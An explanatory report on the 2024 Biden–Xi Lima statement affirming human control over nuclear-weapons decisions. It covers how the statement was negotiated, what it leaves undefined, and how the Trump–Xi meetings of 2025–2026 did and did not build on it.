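# The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and how it could be made firmer

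## What did Biden and Xi affirm in Lima?

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Both governments reported afterwards that they had agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject, referred to here as the Lima statement. It has no signed text, no definitions and no way to check whether either country keeps to it.

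The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and covered Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, North Korean troops in Russia, trade, and American limits on advanced chip sales. It was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. Donald Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier and would take office in January.

### The wording in Washington and Beijing

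Each government published its own readout, a summary of the meeting that the other side did not have to approve. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the sentence before that, which covers artificial intelligence in general, the two presidents agreed that the dangers of AI have to be dealt with, and called for safer systems, more cooperation between countries and uses of AI that benefit everyone. In the sentence after it, which covers military AI, they stressed the need to weigh the potential risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

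The Lima statement doesn't mention AI. It is about AI only because the sentences before and after it are, and because American officials explained it that way. Press reports on the day were firmer than the text. Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the two presidents had agreed that neither nation would turn over control of nuclear weapons to AI programs. Reuters's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) also described an agreement. Bloomberg's wording describes a promise about future conduct, but the statement only affirms "the need to maintain" human control, which expresses a shared opinion about what is desirable and assumes that such control already exists.

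The main Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is close to the American one but shorter. The ministry wrote that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, while the White House wrote that they affirmed it. The ministry left out the sentence on military AI and the words on AI risk and safety, but kept the parts about international cooperation and AI for good.

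About three and a half hours later the ministry posted a second text by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It lists human control among the "common understandings" of the meeting and uses the verb "affirmed". It also includes two points missing from the first text, that the presidents affirmed the need to deal with the risks of AI systems and that they stressed a "prudent and responsible attitude" when developing AI for the military domain. The omission of military AI from the main readout therefore looks more like a choice about emphasis than a rejection by Beijing. But the Chinese-language account printed in Nanhai Today, *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Biden in Lima"), follows the shorter version, so its readers at home would not have learned that Xi had endorsed any caution about military AI.

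The two texts also differ in grammar. In Chinese, the statement on nuclear weapons is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, and translates roughly as "the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control." The link to AI is therefore part of the Chinese sentence, while an English reader has to infer it from the neighbouring sentences. The texts agree in substance, and neither government committed itself to more human control than the other.

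### What kind of commitment it is

The Lima statement is a political declaration, which each government issued in its own readout. Neither readout defines "human control" or "the decision to use". Neither gives the two countries a way to verify that the other is keeping its commitment, or assigns any official or committee to take the matter further. Unlike New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces and expired in February 2026, the Lima statement does not provide for official declarations of what each side has deployed.

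In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the declaration was not a formal agreement. In their account, each government thought it wise for its own reasons to keep humans in control, whether or not the other did the same, and chose to say so at a meeting of leaders. The two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, they write, but not adherence to the policy.

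American officials described the statement in stronger terms. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the readout would present the point as an agreement, but the White House then used the verb "affirmed". A reporter asked him whether China's position had changed, given that Beijing had declined to join other states in a similar declaration, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) had reported in September. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he answered that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside, the California town where Biden and Xi had met a year earlier, that they had it now, and that the reporters could fill in the gaps. His answer is consistent with a real change in China's position, but equally consistent with China having always held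 this view and only now finding a suitable occasion to state it.

If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the arrangement is stable in one way, because a government that restrains itself for its own reasons has no cause to stop if its rival cheats. But that also makes the declaration weak, since it adds little to the reasons each government already had. If one government changed its mind about those reasons, the other could quote the Lima statement back to it, but the statement would offer little else.

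Sullivan said human control over nuclear use was a good place to start because it was straightforward. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he said. Asked how imminent the threat was, he replied that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the longer-term risk that two major nuclear powers, both strong in AI, might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field.

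Sullivan also separated the statement from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. The statement belongs to nuclear risk reduction, which he described as the whole family of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He said he was not projecting further steps and that it was up to China whether to work towards any. When a reporter asked whether he had assurances that Trump would carry the agreement out, he said, "No, obviously not."

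### The systems and the people behind the decision

The decision to use nuclear weapons is made within a larger system of people, sensors, networks and procedures called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Early warning comes first, using satellites, radars and analysis to detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack. Advisers then brief a leader on what has happened and what the options are, and crews and launchers carry out any order. Communications links connect these stages. AI could be used at any point in this system, and most of these points are some distance from the decision that the Lima statement names.

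It is hard to establish how much AI is already in NC3, because every nuclear-armed state keeps its systems secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that machine learning clearly now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They report a working assumption that it is used mainly for support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of nuclear forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice to leaders in a crisis. This agrees with Sullivan's remark about imminent risk, but outsiders have no way to confirm the assumption.

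In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. In China, the order comes from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes an April 2026 Chinese government report that describes command as highly centralised, with the commission raising the alert level when the country is under nuclear threat. The paper also sets out a six-stage alert sequence that outside analysts have pieced together. It begins with day-to-day readiness and passes through three classes of preparation. In the last class, base commanders gain authority to launch, but only once they receive a formal order from the commission. A preparatory order then sets the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites, and the formal order authorises use. The Chinese government's description does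 not make clear whether Xi could give that order alone. In both countries, the known rules already leave the decision to people, which may be why neither government found it hard to affirm human control.

### The two arsenals and no first use

The American arsenal is about six times the size of the Chinese one. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the US military stockpile held about 3,700 warheads as of February 2026. The same team estimates that China has about 620.

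The Chinese figure is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to recently built missile silos, and satellite images have not shown widespread loading of missiles there. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but earlier American forecasts give some reason for caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. China's arsenal is clearly growing, and Kristensen and colleagues believe it is growing faster than those of the other eight nuclear-armed states.

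The readiness of nuclear weapons matters more than their number to whether a human or a machine decides to use them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nuclear-armed states keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, separate from their missiles, and may have deployed as many as 34 by January 2026. Storing warheads this way gives leaders time to decide, because crews have to mount them on missiles before launch.

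Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has presented its nuclear weapons as a means of retaliation, and its defence policy commits it to "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". American officials doubt that China would keep this pledge in every case. The Pentagon judges that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. Chinese officials have also said in private that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy, but note that both countries appear to reserve the option of first use if the stakes were high enough.

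A country that intends only to retaliate can in principle wait until a warhead has landed, so it does not have to act quickly on sensor readings. Under launch on warning, a country fires in response to signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The United States and Russia have long kept silo-based missiles and early-warning systems that allow this. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards the same posture, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike", and cites hundreds of new silos for quick-firing missiles and probably five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese launch battalion was told that an enemy missile would kill its members in five minutes, and the commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The published account left it unclear whether the unit's role was nuclear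 or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues do not regard any of this as proof of a formal change, since the same equipment would also let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without firing on warning. If China did make the change, its leader, like an American president now, would have to decide within minutes whether to launch, relying on sensor data and the software that interprets it.

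### What counts as AI

That software may be of very different kinds. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which engineers write rules in advance, such as sounding the alarm if two separate sensors detect a launch, and the program always follows them. In machine learning, a program learns patterns from examples. It can find things that fixed rules would miss, but its developers often cannot tell why it gave a particular output. It may also fail on cases unlike those it learned from, and training data include almost no real nuclear attacks. Language models are machine-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text, and they can summarise reports, answer questions and draft courses of action.

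The two governments did not specify which of these they had in mind. Read literally, the Lima statement covers them all, because it requires human control without specifying a type of machine. A simple device that fired missiles when a sensor tripped, with no person involved, would breach it as clearly as a language model with launch authority.

The sentence gives little guidance in cases less extreme than these. Most militaries would say they keep a human in the loop, meaning that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. They may also rely heavily on decision support, software that sorts information, predicts outcomes or suggests options for a person who then decides. A president could give the order personally after a program had chosen which radar tracks to show him and ranked the possible responses, and both governments could call that human control.

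As far as outsiders can tell, the United States and China could affirm the Lima statement without changing any of their procedures. What would make it a commitment that constrains them, so that one country gives up a system it would otherwise have built and the other has reason to believe it?

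## How was the statement reached?

### The pledge that did not come at Woodside

A few days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they were expected to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources. Such a pledge would have gone further than the one the presidents eventually made in Lima.

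Others who followed the summit were doubtful. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, Bishop (2023) wrote that he would be shocked by a pledge. He had heard that the summit might produce a working group on AI, which the Chinese side also wanted to use to complain about American technology controls. The experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) were wary of the word "ban", since neither government had shown signs of accepting a binding limit on its use of AI. But they did not think the nuclear half of the report was far-fetched. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, said before the summit that the White House was interested in talking to China about limiting AI's role in nuclear command. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called human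 control over nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit".

Bishop was right. The White House wrote in its readout of the Woodside meeting that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same agreement in two sentences in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Neither text linked AI to nuclear weapons.

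The newspaper's sources may have described an American proposal as though China had already accepted it. Sullivan's later account gives some support to this reading. He wrote in Mint in January 2026 that the Lima sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate, which means that the two sides were already discussing it by the time of Woodside. No comparable evidence supports the newspaper's claim about drones.

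The nuclear point had also proved awkward in a group that included many American allies. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration, a set of voluntary principles on military AI for other countries to endorse, which included a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear use. The United States later removed that passage, and the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins explained why two days before Woodside. According to Breaking Defense, she said that many countries had welcomed the passage but others wanted much more discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, and she did not want it to become a stumbling block. By then 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

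### How American officials came to the subject

American nuclear officials were slow to see why they should say anything about AI. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, two of those involved, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, described how this changed. Vaddi was the National Security Council's senior director for arms control under Biden, and McGuire worked on technology and arms control at the State Department and the White House.

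Vaddi recalled that people in his field felt they had enough problems already. They were arguing over how many more weapons the United States needed, modernisation programmes were running late and over budget, and Russia and China were straining American promises to defend allies. Most of his colleagues could not see what AI would change.

The idea of a formal limit came from outside the nuclear field. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked with the commission, suggested in mid-2021 that the White House declare such a limit. He remembers Defense Department officials finding this strange and asking why anyone would hand such a decision to a machine. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, still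 included a commitment to keep a human in the loop, as a sentence in a paragraph on unintended escalation. McGuire thinks it got through almost because the Defense Department had "bigger fish to fry".

Vaddi said the United States then worked for "a couple of years" to get a similar statement from China. Sullivan said it took "more than a year", perhaps because he was counting from the first serious exchange with Beijing and Vaddi from the American pledge.

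McGuire's account also helps to explain why the Lima statement is so narrow. He called the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to help greatly in detecting attacks. He wanted to limit AI only in the decision to use the weapons, so Chinese reluctance is not the only reason the statement leaves out early warning and advice to leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes Lima as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what McGuire proposed or China accepted.

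### Arms control talks begin and end

Formal arms control talks would have been the obvious place to negotiate the sentence, and they briefly seemed possible in late 2023. On 6 November, nine days before Woodside, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, in Washington. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that this was the first such meeting in nearly five years. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risk. The Chinese side listed topics ranging from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to outer space. In Kuramitsu's report, neither government's account mentions AI. The two sides set no date for another meeting, and a senior American official said afterwards that he would not claim to have learned anything new.

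At Woodside the presidents agreed that their officials would keep consulting on subjects including arms control. The United States then proposed better crisis communications, advance notice of test launches of strategic missiles, and efforts to lower tensions in space. In January 2024 Vaddi said publicly that Washington was still waiting to see whether China would respond. By 1 May Beijing had declined a second meeting and offered no substantive reply, a State Department spokesperson told Hammer (2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). A Chinese embassy spokesman told the United States to "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and said that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep cuts.

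The next day the United States also made its request on AI in public, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match declarations by the United States, Britain and France. *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (Torode, 2024) reports that those three countries had declared that only humans, never AI, would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons. According to The News International's copy of the story, *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, Dean added that such a statement would also be very welcome from the P5, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

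On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that there would be no new round of arms control talks. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the United States was fully responsible (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The dispute over Taiwan was real, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) describes the July announcement as confirming a rejection. China had turned down the follow-up meeting at least eleven weeks earlier, when its embassy gave a different reason, the size of the largest arsenals.

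Four months later, China nevertheless affirmed a sentence about nuclear weapons. It could do so without reversing its July decision because both governments presented the sentence as part of their discussion of AI, and Sullivan kept it separate from arms control. Neither government has said it presented the sentence this way to get around the July decision, but doing so had that effect.

### The Geneva talks on AI

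The government talks on AI promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and industry. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was the Chinese co-chair, according to Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese readout (2024). The White House listed no defence ministry or armed service on either side.

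The two delegations wanted to discuss different things. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to talk in detail about the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the export controls. In WVIA's interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Chinese delegates were professional and courteous but had chosen not to take the risks seriously and had sought geopolitical advantage.

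Most of these accounts are American, and the Chinese one describes the mood more favourably. The official tone shows in the title of an article in the state-run Global Times, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. But the two sides agree on the main point. The Chinese government reported that its delegates had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions, a phrase that RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, singled out as a key part of the readout. From Beijing's point of view, it made little sense to discuss AI safety with a government that was trying to limit China's access to AI. Bishop had predicted this complaint six months earlier.

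The Lima sentence probably did not come out of the Geneva talks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote that the talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making". They did not say who believed this, but the list of delegates is consistent with it. There had also been no second round to take up the subject by May 2026, when Geneva was still the only dialogue of its kind, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Sullivan, who had more reason than most to defend the meeting, concedes in Mint that it produced no significant results. He adds that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work, but he does not name them, so we can't tell whether they included nuclear weapons.

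### From Geneva to Lima

The successful part of the negotiation is the least documented. Sullivan, Vaddi and McGuire do not say in these accounts who drafted the final sentence, in which meetings the two sides discussed it, or when China accepted it. Renshaw and Hunnicutt mention that scholars and retired officials had resumed semi-official exchanges on nuclear weapons by then, but the Chinese participants in those exchanges said that their country's policies had not changed and that Western assessments were exaggerated.

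The two governments' public actions that autumn gave no sign that they were getting closer. In September China declined to join other states in a declaration on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes it as explicitly prohibiting the use of AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The memorandum at least meant that the United States had already required of its own officials what it was asking of China.

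The Americans seem to have given up most of the detail they wanted in return for having China say anything at all. In May Dean had asked for a declaration that only humans, and never AI, would decide. The Lima statement contains neither "only" nor "never", and does not mention AI. It covers only the decision itself, while the American pledge of 2022 also covered the actions that inform a president's decision and those that carry it out. Vaddi calls the Lima statement "a much simpler, less expansive statement". He would not call it an agreement, but he thinks getting the same sentence into two readouts counts as a win by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China.

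### Suspicion of Washington, and the Russian problem

Sullivan says the negotiation took a long time because no agreement with the Chinese government comes easily, especially on security. He names two obstacles.

One is suspicion of American proposals. In Mint he describes Chinese officials as "inherently skeptical of US risk-reduction proposals", and he told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A fair amount of independent evidence supports this. The embassy responded to the arms control proposals by saying that the larger arsenals should shrink first. That is a reasonable position for the weaker side, since rules agreed while one country is ahead may help keep it ahead. Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military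 practices because it regards the word as politically charged and without objective meaning. This makes it more notable that the Chinese Foreign Ministry accepted a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI in its second Lima text.

The other obstacle was Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan writes that bilateral talks with the Americans on AI and nuclear security "would open daylight between Russia and China". Three of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had already made the pledge. As long as China and Russia both held back, each could present its silence as a shared objection to American rule-making. Once China affirmed human control, Russia would be the only one of the five without such a statement. The July halt to arms control talks had just moved China closer to Russia. Analysts cited in Reuters' *China says it has halted arms control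 talks with US over Taiwan* (2024) said that Beijing was joining Moscow in refusing to talk to Washington about limiting a nuclear arms race.

It is harder to judge how much the Russian problem mattered. Sullivan is the only participant to raise it here, and he has an interest in making a one-sentence result look hard-won. China had also already shown before Lima that it did not always follow Russia on military AI. In 2023, a UN resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. Russia voted against it and China abstained. An abstention strains a partnership less than a joint statement with the American president does, so Sullivan may still be right that Lima was a more awkward step.

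### Why did China agree?

The best-supported explanation is that the statement required almost no change from China's armed forces. Chinese procedures already reserved the launch order for the top leadership, and China's policy of no first use gave it less reason than most nuclear states to want a fast automatic response. China's refusals in the same period support this explanation. It turned down missile-test notifications, crisis communications and space measures, all of which would have required new conduct and some of which would have required it to share information. The human control statement required neither. Sullivan's objection that nothing is easy with Beijing does not conflict with this, because it concerns diplomatic difficulties over matters such as trust and relations with Russia. But the explanation does not account for the date, because the statement would have required just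 as little of China's armed forces a year earlier at Woodside.

The approaching end of Biden's presidency might explain the statement's timing. Lima was his last meeting with Xi as president, and according to the White House, they used it to review their work since Woodside, including on AI risk. That gave officials on both sides a reason to finish what they could. China could also agree knowing that Biden would have no time to ask for a next step. This is an inference from the calendar, however, and none of the American participants gives it as China's reason. Most of the negotiation took place before anyone knew who would win the election. Beijing also didn't save the sentence to trade with Trump, as it could have done if it had thought the sentence valuable.

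There is more direct evidence that China wanted standing in AI governance. Before the Geneva talks, Zhao told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and to show itself as a responsible power willing to lead. Although he was talking about Geneva, the Chinese readout of Lima fits his description well, since it made human control one item in a list about governing AI for the good of all. China had passed up a similar chance two months before, when it stayed out of the September declaration, which counts against this explanation. But in September China would have been one signatory among many to a text in the style of the "responsible" AI rules that it associates with Washington, whereas in Lima it spoke as one of two equals and published its own version of the wording.

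Chinese leaders may really have been worried. In the full Los Angeles Times interview, Sullivan said that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed in private to understand that AI required some form of cooperation, and that they had authorised it out of conviction. He also said that their sense of urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process. The dismissive reception the Americans met in Geneva does not settle the matter, because the argument there was about advanced AI escaping human control in general, and a government can find that far-fetched and still not want software launching its missiles. But the evidence for real concern is mainly one American official's impression of private conversations, and a leader who wanted Washington to keep talking would have had reason to give that impression.

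These motives are compatible. Most likely, China agreed because the statement didn't oblige it to do anything further and improved its standing, and Biden's departure set the date. Some Chinese experts have since recommended keeping the statement free of further obligations for now. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the consensus on human control a solid foundation, but advises the two countries to deepen such principles before "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". American proposals for definitions and checks would therefore meet the same resistance as the missile-test notifications did, unless Beijing had changed its view of the risk, or of what it could get in return, since 2024.

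## Have Trump and Xi kept or widened it?

As far as outsiders can tell, the Trump administration has neither repeated the Lima statement nor withdrawn it. Trump has met Xi four times since returning to office, in South Korea in October 2025 and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. After the last meeting, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on AI in warfare that would reach far beyond nuclear weapons. Neither government included it in its written statements after the talks.

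### South Korea and Beijing

The White House presented the meeting in South Korea as a trade deal. According to its *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, drop most of its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers.

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 came closer to nuclear policy, at least in its language. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear specialists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first, and a rule about human control would fit easily under that heading. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic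 Stability in Beijing* says the two governments define the phrase differently. The council, an American policy institute, also thought the summit's new trade board would leave AI and military technology "outside the room".

The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals from Beijing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by Chinese scholars, was more positive and said the meeting had helped the two countries treat AI more pragmatically. The two governments did set up talks on AI four months later, which gives this view some support. But there is no sign that either president returned to the Lima statement in South Korea or in Beijing.

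### Two accounts of Washington

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials proposed a dialogue at the meeting in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese state news agency called the exchanges candid and constructive in a report published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

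The leaders finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Late that Friday night, however, the White House published a fact sheet that listed two results on AI. According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official name for AI in general since that month.

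China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published nearly the same sentences the next day, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, but the State Council still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with American accounts of what Xi has accepted.

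The shared sentences do not mention human control, but the Chinese government's separate readout of the meeting does. Lonergan quotes the line "AI must be kept under human control." The White House's passage on SI has no such line. Xi also spoke publicly at the White House on 24 September of a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position.

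Lonergan thinks Xi's line in September echoes the Lima statement. The wording is similar, but the Lima statement says that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Xi's line covers AI as a whole. A government could satisfy it by regulating civilian AI companies and leaving its armed forces alone. The roles have also reversed since the Geneva talks two years earlier, where the Americans raised the loss of human control. This time Xi raised human control with Trump, who wanted to leave things as they were.

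### Bessent's claim after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

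Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents had discussed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting. Trump's remarks are consistent with Bessent's account. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what the guardrails were, or whether they applied to weapons. The White House had not answered The Epoch Times's request for more information when the paper published its story, reposted as Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

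The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the Xinhua report, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's own remark. The Chinese government did report a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, which also noted that Washington had not yet published its own account. The following week VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent had described.

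There are two plausible explanations for the gap. Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, and Bessent may have made it sound more specific and more military than Xi intended. Or the two leaders may have discussed military AI, and the Chinese government preferred not to publicise it. After the Lima meeting, China's main readout left out a point on military AI that its second text included, which gives some support to the second explanation. Nothing published by late November shows which is right. Until Beijing confirms it, Bessent's statement is best treated as an American official's account of a conversation.

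### The declaration with Putin

On the same day, Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

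The fourth point would have been an obvious place for the Lima sentence, which two of the three governments had already affirmed. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three published the declaration, in versions that differ mainly in the order of the countries' names. Russia may have been the obstacle, as Sullivan says it had been to similar language before. It is equally possible that nobody proposed the sentence.

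The sentence about nuclear war has gained much of its standing through repetition. Ronald Reagan used it in an address to Congress in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union put it into a joint statement the following year. It defines no terms and provides for no inspections, yet American and Russian presidents were still willing to sign up to it 41 years later, this time with China. The Lima sentence could gain similar standing, but only if later leaders repeat it, and they did not do so in Shenzhen.

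The new dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up human control. But the three leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin told reporters that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

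### How Bessent's version differs from Lima

The commitment Bessent described would cover much more than the Lima statement does, if China confirmed it. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of targets, the use of missile defences and attacks by drones, as well as the use of nuclear weapons. But later in the same interview Bessent referred more narrowly to "major military actions", and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That last wording would allow a country to use drones that picked their own targets in a war that people had already started, which the first wording would rule out.

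American plans fit the narrower wording better. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. An administration setting up such a command is unlikely to have promised that a person will take part in every military decision a machine makes. If the promise covers only the start of a major operation, it requires little change, because no government is known to have handed that decision to software.

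In Lima the two governments affirmed human *control* over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bessent also spoke more loosely, of humans being *involved* in decisions that SI makes. That could describe an officer who watches a screen and can interrupt. Read literally, Bessent's wording is less strict than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, though it applies to many more situations. It may be unfair to read a television interview this closely, but there is no other text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. The two governments have not agreed on such definitions for nuclear weapons, let alone for military operations in general.

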